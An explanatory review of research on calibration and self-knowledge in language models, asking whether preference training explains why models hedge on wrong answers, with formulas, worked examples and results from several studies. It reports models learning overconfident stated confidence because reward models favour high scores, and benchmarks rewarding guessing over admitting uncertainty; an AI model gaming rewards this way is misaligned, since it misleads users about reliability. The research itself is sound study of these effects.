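# Calibration and self-knowledge in language models: testing without tools whether preference training explains the pattern

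## What calibration and self-knowledge mean, and how each is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, hedge some of their answers, either with a phrase such as "I believe" or, if the user asks for a number, with a confidence level such as 40%. *Calibration* is the agreement between this confidence and the model's accuracy. If a model is calibrated, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. No model meets that standard exactly, but many hedge more on the questions they get wrong, and researchers disagree about why.

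One explanation is *self-knowledge*, meaning information a model has about its own chance of being right that an outsider could not infer from the question. Two other explanations don't require such information. Human raters may have rewarded hedging during training on the kinds of question that models happen to get wrong. Or a model may have learned from its training text which questions are hard for people, or for AI systems in general.

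### How training shapes confidence

A developer first trains a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. At each position the network outputs a probability for every token that could follow, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that this penalty is lowest on average only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. A network that gives 90% to a continuation that follows 60% of the time therefore has a higher average penalty than one that gives it 60%.

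So pretraining pushes a model towards calibration about text, which is not always calibration about facts. If most web pages repeat an error, the right prediction gives that error a high probability. The same pressure can also make a model overconfident. Guo and colleagues observed in image and document classifiers that once a large network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can still lower the penalty by raising its confidence. Their larger networks were overconfident on new examples.

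A model that has only been pretrained does little except continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then continues with fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two tidy sentences. Much of the difference comes from preference training, which makes a model more likely to give answers that human raters prefer.

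Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote model answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for the same prompt; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. On these pairs the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a single score *r*. For a preferred answer *y_w* and a rejected answer *y_l*, the training lowers

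$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference between two scores thus stands for the log odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. In the last step a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, less a penalty for drifting away from the model that imitated the contractors. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later and simpler method, skips the separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

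What this does to confidence follows from a formula that Lambert derives. Write π_ref for the probabilities before preference training and β for the strength of the penalty on drift. The ideal result of the training is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose a model gave 60% to one answer and 40% to another. If both earn the same reward, the split stays the same. If the first earns β more, the split becomes about 80 to 20. Truth affects the result only through the raters, who may prefer the first answer because it is right or because it sounds assured. OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors to consider truthfulness, but to put helpfulness first when producing training data. It asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

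Training after the pretraining stage has expanded since 2022. Lambert describes preference training as one of three methods used at this point, along with instruction tuning (imitation of good answers) and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Most of the popular data sets for DPO and similar methods now consist of ratings by a strong AI model instead of a person. A released chat model differs from its pretrained version by all of these stages, so a difference in confidence between the two may come from any of them. The other stages are therefore confounds in a test of preference training, meaning other causes that could produce the same result.

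### Token probability and stated confidence

A tester can measure a model's confidence from its probabilities or from its text. *Token probability* is the probability the model assigns to its answer when generating it. For an answer of several tokens, it is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Every extra token shrinks the product, so researchers often correct for length by taking the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). The product also depends on the exact wording, so "Oslo" and "The answer is Oslo" have different probabilities even though they make the same claim.

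*Stated confidence* is the confidence a model expresses in words or numbers. When a model writes "80%", the figure is itself made of generated tokens, and nothing forces it to equal the token probability of the answer it accompanies. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. They add that users see only the text, including hedges and refusals.

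The way a model is asked for its confidence also affects the result, perhaps more than most studies allow for. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) put questions to five small Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba and measured confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. If the formats measured one stable quantity, the results would correlate strongly, but the rank correlation was 0.13 between number and label and −0.07 between number and choice. Of 15,000 numbers, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Under this scoring, answering is better than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, yet the models passed in about 27% of the cases where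 they gave a number of 90 or more. Larger and newer models may be more consistent, but testing that requires more than one question format.

### Three measures

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The tester sorts N answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin B_m by the number of answers in it:

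$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

A perfect ECE is zero, but the result depends on the choice of bins, sometimes heavily. In the Qwen study, a classifier that estimated confidence from the models' internal activations had an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10 bins on the same 842 questions.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

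$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that nobody can improve their expected score by reporting anything other than the true probability. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% gives an expected squared penalty of 0.21, while reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. Without the square, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so false certainty would score better. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining is also proper. ECE is not proper because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe, a model can push its ECE towards zero by attaching the overall accuracy of the data set to every answer.

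*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Random ranking would give 0.5, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, and *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives an example in which all the values are below 1% but the AUROC is perfect.

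### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 80% confidence on 50 of them and gets 40 right, and it gives 40% confidence on the other 50 and gets 20 right. Confidence equals accuracy in both groups, so ECE is 0. The 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones form 2,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,200 pairs and equal confidence in 1,000. Ties count as half, so AUROC is 1,700/2,400, or about 0.71.

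If further training shifts the model's stated confidence levels to 95% and 75% without changing its answers, the gaps are 15 and 35 points, and ECE rises to 0.25. AUROC stays at 0.71 because the ranking of the answers by confidence is unchanged. A different model that also gets 60 of the 100 right, but states 60% confidence in every answer, has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
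|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on one half, 40% on the other | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 95% on one half, 75% on the other | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Good calibration therefore does not prove self-knowledge, since the model that attaches 60% to every answer is perfectly calibrated but has no information about any single one. A model can also have self-knowledge despite bad calibration. The shifted model is badly overconfident, but its statements separate the two groups as well as before. The shift changed its *response bias*, a general tendency to sound sure or to hedge regardless of the question.

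An outsider can correct the shift with histogram binning, one of the methods that Guo and colleagues review, which replaces each level of confidence with the accuracy observed at that level. Here, 95% would become 80% and 75% would become 40%. This can't help the model that attaches 60% to everything. It also couldn't help if training pushed both groups to 95%, because the model's text would no longer reflect any information it held about the difference between them. The Qwen models come close to that case, since nearly nine tenths of their numbers are 90 or above.

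The Brier score combines the two properties, which is why the overconfident model scores worse than the uninformative one in the table. A standard decomposition separates them: the score equals reliability (squared calibration error) minus resolution (how far accuracy differs between levels of confidence) plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues applied it to the verbal labels and to an alternative signal, the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. On the 842 matched questions, the labels had about half the ECE of the agreement signal (0.037 against 0.070) but also half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064), so ECE alone would rank the less informative signal higher. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, the calibrated verbal confidence never rose above 50%. It stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%, much as the invented model's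 confidence stays close to 60%.

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that AUROC can change with the difficulty of the task, even though it ignores the absolute level of confidence. In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that calibration measures can make a model appear to judge its answers better simply because the task is easy.

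Their remedy comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that models each answer to a two-choice question as the result of comparing a noisy internal quantity with a threshold. The quantity's typical value depends on which option is correct, and the distance between the two typical values, d′, measures ability at the task. The position of the threshold measures response bias, and further thresholds divide the answers into levels of confidence. A related measure, meta-d′, expresses on the same scale how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports the ratio of meta-d′ to d′. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information that went into the answers, and a ratio of 0 means that it carries no information about whether they are right.

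### Self-knowledge and general difficulty

These statistics measure the separation but not its source. The question "Who was mayor of Tromsø in 1931?" concerns a local office in a small Norwegian city long ago, so anyone can guess that most models will fail it. But a model whose training text happened to include the city's council records many times might give the right name nine times in ten. This model's confidence would be low if it relied on general difficulty knowledge, meaning knowledge of which questions are hard for people or for AI systems at large, and about 90% if it relied on self-knowledge.

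Most test questions are not like this one, because what is hard for other models is usually hard for the model under test. General difficulty knowledge alone can therefore produce an AUROC well above 0.5. The two kinds of knowledge lead to different predictions only where a model departs from the average, and an ordinary test set may contain few such questions. A tester therefore needs to compare the model with an outsider, meaning a predictor that has the question but no access to the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used a control of this kind on models' predictions of their own behaviour and found that asking about "capable AI agents in general" predicted that behaviour just as well as asking about the model itself.

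In the Qwen study, Ghosh and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree with one another, using the network's internal activations before it had generated anything. For factual questions, the probes usually worked from the first or second layer on. But in nine of eleven cases, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at that depth. Ghosh and colleagues rightly do not treat the early signal as evidence that the network has computed anything about its own recall.

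In the same results, however, the probe at its best layer beat the word-based classifier in all eleven cases. For the 7-billion-parameter pretrained model on questions about well-known subjects, for instance, the probe's AUROC was 0.93 and the classifier's was 0.79. The comparison favors the probe, because its best layer was chosen from 21, and it concerns agreement among answers rather than their correctness. Still, some of what the later layers carry seems to go beyond a word count of the question.

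### Monitoring and control

A language model may have good information about its own errors and still fail to act on it. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, supply terms for this from a theory of human memory. They divide the mind into an object level, which does the remembering, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. In *monitoring*, information flows up to the meta level. In *control*, information flows back down and starts, continues or stops an activity. People can fail at this too. Students told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it went on to recall 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens also treat people's reports about their own minds as data to explain, distortions included, rather than as a clear view of what goes on inside. A language model's stated confidence should be treated with the same caution.

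*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the scheme to 20 language models, which had to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. Eight models withdrew wrong answers clearly more often than right ones. Five kept at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although all its answers on four of the five tasks were right. Cacioli interprets the behaviour of the five models that kept nearly everything as consistent with monitoring without control. It is equally consistent with no monitoring, because a behavioural test cannot detect information that doesn't affect what the model does.

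Tools also make self-knowledge harder to measure. A model that can call a calculator, a search engine or a human reviewer may do so out of trained habit whenever a question looks like arithmetic or recent news, which then looks like good judgement about its own limits. Removing the tools rules out that habit as an explanation, and a tester can then check whether the model's confidence still tracks its errors when it can use only what it learned in training.

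## The case that preference training produces the pattern

A model that opens one answer with "certainly" and another with "I believe" may only be repeating a style that earned good ratings. If so, its hedges would match its errors only where raters happened to like caution on questions the model gets wrong. There is good evidence that the training after pretraining changes how confident a model is, but it is much harder to show that this training creates the link between confidence and correctness.

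### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company gave GPT-4 part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and recorded the token probability of each of the letters A to D. ECE across all four options was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, so a loss of ability doesn't explain the worse calibration.

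One explanation is that reward training changes what the probability of an answer letter means. If a model can't tell apart a group of questions where A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, it minimizes the pretraining penalty by giving A a probability of 60%. But if each right answer earns one point, the model does best by choosing A every time. With average rewards of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and a drift penalty β of 0.1, the formula for the ideal result of preference training multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.4. The model would then choose A 92% of the time, although it has learned nothing new about the questions.

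No comparable figures seem to exist for today's leading commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine recent technical reports and model cards, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe the review as illustrative rather than complete. Outsiders can't produce these figures for a closed model because they have no access to its pretrained version.

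Researchers can compare open-weight models before and after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, did this on MMLU with six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. With the same plain prompt, average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 for the pretrained versions and 0.19 for the post-trained ones. Adding the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns, raised the post-trained average to 0.22. ECE rose only from 0.06 to 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smallest Gemma. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, also found in three matched pairs of models that instruction tuning raised confidence and worsened calibration, with little change in accuracy.

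These comparisons do not separate the effect of preference training from the effects of other training stages. They also measure token probability, but the claim that raters rewarded a manner of speaking needs evidence about stated confidence.

### From the reward model to stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for such evidence in the reward model. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10. They then attached a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), so the score was unrelated to the answer's quality.

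Without confidence scores attached, the reward model ArmoRM preferred the better answer in 2,737 of 2,968 cases, or 92%. Leng and colleagues then showed it the same answer twice, once with a high score and once with a low one. It preferred the version with the high score in 97% of cases when the answer was good and in 87% when it was bad. When they attached low scores to the better answers and high scores to the worse ones, ArmoRM chose the better answer only 41% of the time. Tülu 2 DPO, which can serve as its own reward model because it was trained with DPO, had a weaker bias. It preferred the version with the higher score about 60% of the time for both good and bad answers.

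Leng and colleagues note that the data sets for reward models generally contain no confidence scores, so the experiment doesn't show that human raters prefer high ones. A reward model has probably generalised from some related feature of the preferred answers, perhaps an assured tone, but nobody has shown which.

The language model picks up the bias when PPO trains it to get higher rewards from the reward model. If the same answer gets a higher reward when followed by "9" than by "4", the language model will write "9" more often on every kind of question.

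To test this, Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, starting from versions trained only by imitation (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). In one run they used PPO on ordinary prompts. In another they added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so that the biased reward acted directly on stated confidence. They also tried two corrections.

PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model on copies of the same answers with high and low confidence scores, so that it learns to grade a preferred answer higher when the confidence score is high and a rejected answer higher when the confidence score is low. One reward model preferred the high score on 94% of the rejected answers before this fine-tuning and on 38% after it.

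PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. It removes the confidence score from the text, grades the bare answer as r̂, and compares the grade with a running average Δ of recent grades. With the stated confidence s rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final reward is

$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5)$$

An answer graded one point above average gains 0.8 if the model stated 90% confidence and loses 0.6 if it stated 20%. For an answer graded one point below average, the signs reverse. Both methods use the reward model's score as a stand-in for correctness, without any information about which answers are true.

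The results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, show the differences clearly. The model answered without writing out its reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| PPO, with confidence requests | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
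| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that estimate, the model's average stated confidence was about 93% before preference training, 94% after ordinary PPO and nearly 100% after PPO with confidence requests. In the last case, the reward bias left almost no variation in the confidence scores, and AUROC fell nearly to chance.

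Ordinary PPO did much less. It lowered ECE compared with SFT in 13 of the 24 comparisons in Leng and colleagues' table, so they overstate their results when they write that it raised ECE. ECE fell mainly because accuracy rose. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy with written reasoning rose from 55% to 74%, and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 although the model's confidence stayed near the maximum.

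CDPO applies the PPO-M idea to DPO. It keeps the original DPO loss and adds terms that favour high confidence after preferred answers and low confidence after rejected ones. In Mistral 7B, it cut ECE from 0.177 to 0.051 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.291 to 0.104 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But on the science questions of SciQ, ECE with direct answers rose slightly, from 0.085 to 0.097.

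Preference training is therefore a cause of overstated confidence, but it can't be the only one, because models without it also overstate their confidence when asked for a number. The SFT version of Llama was already at 93%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked their models for a percentage for each of the four options in turn, and the pretrained versions had an average ECE of 0.39, against 0.61 for the post-trained versions in chat format.

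### Why prediction calibrates and reward need not

Pretraining yields much better calibration when confidence is measured from the model's answers than from its claims about them. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample 50 answers to a question and use a program to group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. A model has *semantic calibration* if, for example, among the questions where 70% of its samples agree, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

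Suppose instead that the most common answer to such questions is right only 60% of the time. If the model lowered that answer's probability from 70% to 60% on all of them, its average logarithmic penalty would fall from about 0.696 to 0.673, counting all other answers as one. Pretraining searches for reductions of this kind. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment that depends only on its level of agreement can lower the penalty.

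To apply this theorem to real models, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. Whether the adjustment is easy depends on what the network can compute in advance. To make a Paris-type answer less likely, the network has to change the probabilities from the first token on, before any wording is fixed. It therefore needs an early estimate of how often it would give each answer, but it doesn't need to identify the correct one. For this part of the argument, Nakkiran and colleagues prove only weaker statements, and they present the whole mechanism as a conjecture.

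Reinforcement learning removes the guarantee, because the proof depends on the logarithmic penalty and a model trained for reward no longer minimises that penalty. Such a model could still be well calibrated, but the theory gives no reason to expect it. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, removes the guarantee for a different reason. On a hard mathematics problem, the network usually can't predict its final answer until it has done the reasoning, so it lacks the early estimate that the adjustment requires.

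Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, mostly towards overconfidence. With chain of thought, pretrained models were underconfident on mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but their sampled answers varied more than that accuracy warranted.

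They also checked the condition about early estimates directly. They trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 models to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would give each answer. The easier this was to learn, the better calibrated the model was.

One useful comparison covers three versions of Mistral 7B: the pretrained model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with DPO applied after the fine-tuning. Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. Most comparisons don't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training as this one does, though it covers only a single family of small models.

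Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) reach a similar view of the training methods in *Know When You're Wrong*. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same penalty as pretraining, so it pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, keep moving probability towards whichever answer gets even a slightly higher reward. The DPO loss doesn't tie an answer's probability to a frequency either.

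They then trained Qwen3-4B on the same seven benchmarks with each method. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option for multiple-choice questions, and as the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct for open questions.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Further SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
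| Further GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Further DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The table supports the theory less than the abstract suggests. GRPO and DPO both ended with a lower ECE than the released model, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. The released model had already been through GRPO, so the experiment mostly shows that supervised training can repair calibration. The training data also included examples of right and wrong answers with the correct "Yes" or "No", so the SFT version was trained directly to judge its answers. GRPO also rewarded correctness rather than what a rater liked.

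Xie and colleagues sorted the answers to TriviaQA questions into ten equal groups by confidence. In the fifth group, the SFT version had an average confidence of 46% and an accuracy of 44%, and in the sixth both were 64%. The GRPO version's confidence rose from 1% in the fifth group, where accuracy was 44%, to 96% in the sixth, where accuracy was 67%. A model that earns a point for each correct "Yes" or "No" should behave this way, choosing "No" whenever an answer is less likely than not to be correct and "Yes" whenever it is more likely. The GRPO version's probabilities had become useless as estimates, yet its AUROC on these questions was 0.869, higher than the released model's 0.829.

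### Rewards for guessing, and for the model's own answers

A model can also show confidence by answering at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and evaluation reward guessing, as exams do when wrong answers carry no penalty. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while admitting uncertainty earns none. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states formally that under right-or-wrong grading, the best strategy never includes declining to answer.

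If a wrong answer lost c points, answering would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded c/(1+c). That threshold is 50% with a one-point penalty and zero with no penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, since a few extra hallucination tests wouldn't change what developers optimise for. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) supports the basic claim with an experiment in which raising or lowering the reward for "I don't know" directly changed the balance between accuracy and false answers.

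This incentive acts through benchmarks and rewards for correct answers as well as human ratings, so it is broader than preference training. Like the reward models' bias, it mainly affects response bias. It moves the threshold at which a model answers but doesn't determine what information the model compares with that threshold.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model's stated confidence depends partly on who appears to have written the answer. They showed post-trained models a question and an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. Putting it in the assistant's turn raised average confidence by 18 points when the models gave a percentage and by 27 points, on a scale of 100, when they gave a verbal label. Calibration was better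 when the answer was in the user's turn.

Question difficulty and the model's knowledge of the subject can't explain the gap, because both were the same in the two conditions. Developers usually introduce the chat template during post-training, so the model probably learned the habit then. However, the test can't show whether the model learned it from ratings or from imitating example conversations in which the assistant is nearly always right.

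### Can a shift in level create discrimination?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how confident models are overall, but the original puzzle was that they are more confident on the questions they get right. A general push towards confidence can't produce that difference. Suppose training adds the same bonus on every question for stating high confidence. Under the formula for the ideal result of preference training, the odds that the model writes "9" instead of "6" then grow by the same factor on every question. If those odds were the same across questions before training, they will still be the same afterwards.

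However, a uniform bonus can destroy discrimination. Suppose a model writes only "9" or "6", and before training it writes "9" on half of the questions it gets right and a quarter of those it gets wrong. Its AUROC is 0.625. If training multiplies the odds of "9" by ten, those shares become 91% and 77%, and AUROC falls to 0.57. If it multiplies the odds by a hundred, the shares become 99% and 97%, and AUROC falls to 0.51. This is close to what happened to Llama when Leng and colleagues used the biased reward model to grade its confidence scores. PPO-C, by contrast, improved calibration without improving discrimination. It cut ECE on CommonsenseQA to less than a quarter of the SFT level but left AUROC unchanged.

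A defender of the preference view can reply that the bonus need not be the same for every topic. Raters may like caution about drug doses and assurance about capital cities, and training would then teach a model which topics call for a hedge. Developers do train models to hold back on some topics. For GPT-4, OpenAI used automatic graders that rewarded the model for refusing some categories of request and for answering others. An early version refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, and a later one answered and added a health warning. That training was for safety, but the same method could teach a model to hedge on medicine.

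Such lessons could produce a respectable AUROC without any self-knowledge. For example, a model might get 90% of 50 geography questions right and 60% of 50 medical questions. If it has learned to state 90% confidence on all geography questions and 60% on all medical ones, its AUROC is 0.70 over the whole set. Within either subject it is 0.5, because the model states the same confidence every time. A tester who calculates AUROC only over the whole set would miss this.

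CDPO shows that ratings can teach finer distinctions than these. On GSM8K with written reasoning, it raised the AUROC of Mistral's stated confidence from 0.53 to 0.72, using only data on which answers were preferred. GSM8K contains only school mathematics problems, so a rule about topics can't explain the gain. The model must have used something that varies between problems, such as the length of the problem, signs of trouble in its own working, or information about its own ability. The ratings trained it to report that information, but they couldn't have supplied it for problems that no rater had seen. The same issue arises with training that directly rewards calibrated confidence.

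The pretrained models in the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues are the hardest evidence for the preference view to explain. If a model's most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where 70% of its samples agree, and on 40% of those where 40% agree, then its confidence already separates easier questions from harder ones before any preference training. The theory also requires the network to estimate its own likely answers. A defender can fairly point out that agreement among samples is not a verbal hedge, and that nobody had trained those models to use cautious language. Preference training could still be the whole reason a chat model expresses doubt in words on one subject and not on another. To show that, a tester would have to compare stated confidence within a single subject, before and after preference training, in models that share the same earlier training stages.

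## The case that models have self-knowledge which training hides or shifts

A chat model that writes "95%" after every answer may still hold information about which answers are wrong. On this view, pretraining gives a network a usable estimate of its own chance of being right, and later training changes only how the model expresses that estimate. Training may shift the stated confidence, in which case an outsider can correct it. It may also hide the estimate, so that the stated confidence stops varying even though token probabilities, repeated samples or internal activations still separate right answers from wrong ones. If the view is correct, testers should find the information in pretrained models and be able to recover it from preference-trained ones with little effort.

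### P(True) and P(IK)

The best-known early evidence comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Preference training can't explain their main results, because these models had not had any.

To measure P(True), they have the model sample an answer, then show it the question again with that answer as a proposal and ask it to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability mostly stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. This fits the view well, since the examples seem to have taught the models how to use the scale, while much of the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones was already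 there.

The models did even better on short-answer tasks when the prompt listed five of their own sampled answers before asking about one of them. But an outsider who read the same list would also doubt an answer that appeared only once.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimate, from the question alone, of how likely it is to answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and recorded the share that were right. They then fine-tuned the whole network, with a small extra output attached, to predict that share before generating an answer. The table gives the AUROC of the largest model's predictions after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together.

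| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (story completion) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (not used in training) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

After training on trivia, the model's predictions ranked arithmetic problems well, but their ranking was weak on stories, code and word problems. Calibration failed more widely, with predictions mostly too low on new tasks. On LAMBADA they were so uniformly low that the Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would have scored. On arithmetic the Brier score was 0.194, and it fell to 0.042 once the training included arithmetic. The arithmetic error looks like a shift that a correction could repair, but the LAMBADA error doesn't, because the ranking was poor too.

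P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. It was 18% for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the training had used only questions without added text. A score that measured only how obscure the topic is would not have risen this much. But a person who saw the article would also have called the question easy.

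In a quick experiment in the same paper, Kadavath and colleagues tested a model after RLHF. Its token probabilities were badly calibrated, but adjusting them with a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem. This means dividing all the log probabilities by 2.5, then rescaling the resulting probabilities to add up to one. A split of 90 to 10 between two options becomes about 71 to 29. The same temperature worked on three different evaluations. If preference training had scrambled which questions received high confidence, one temperature could not have corrected both ends of the calibration curve. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature can fix.

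### Asking preference-trained models for a number

Users of a closed model usually can't see its token probabilities or adjust its temperature after the fact. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) therefore tested whether such models could state confidence that was better calibrated than their probabilities. They used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat. They estimated an answer's probability by sampling ten answers and taking the share that agreed with the most common one. For stated confidence, they asked for either one guess with a probability or several guesses with a probability each.

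Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than sampled probabilities. When ChatGPT had to give four guesses, the ECE of its stated confidence was 0.054 on TriviaQA, against 0.140 for the sampled probabilities. On the science questions of SciQ the figures were 0.065 and 0.256, and on TruthfulQA 0.203 and 0.451. Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives.

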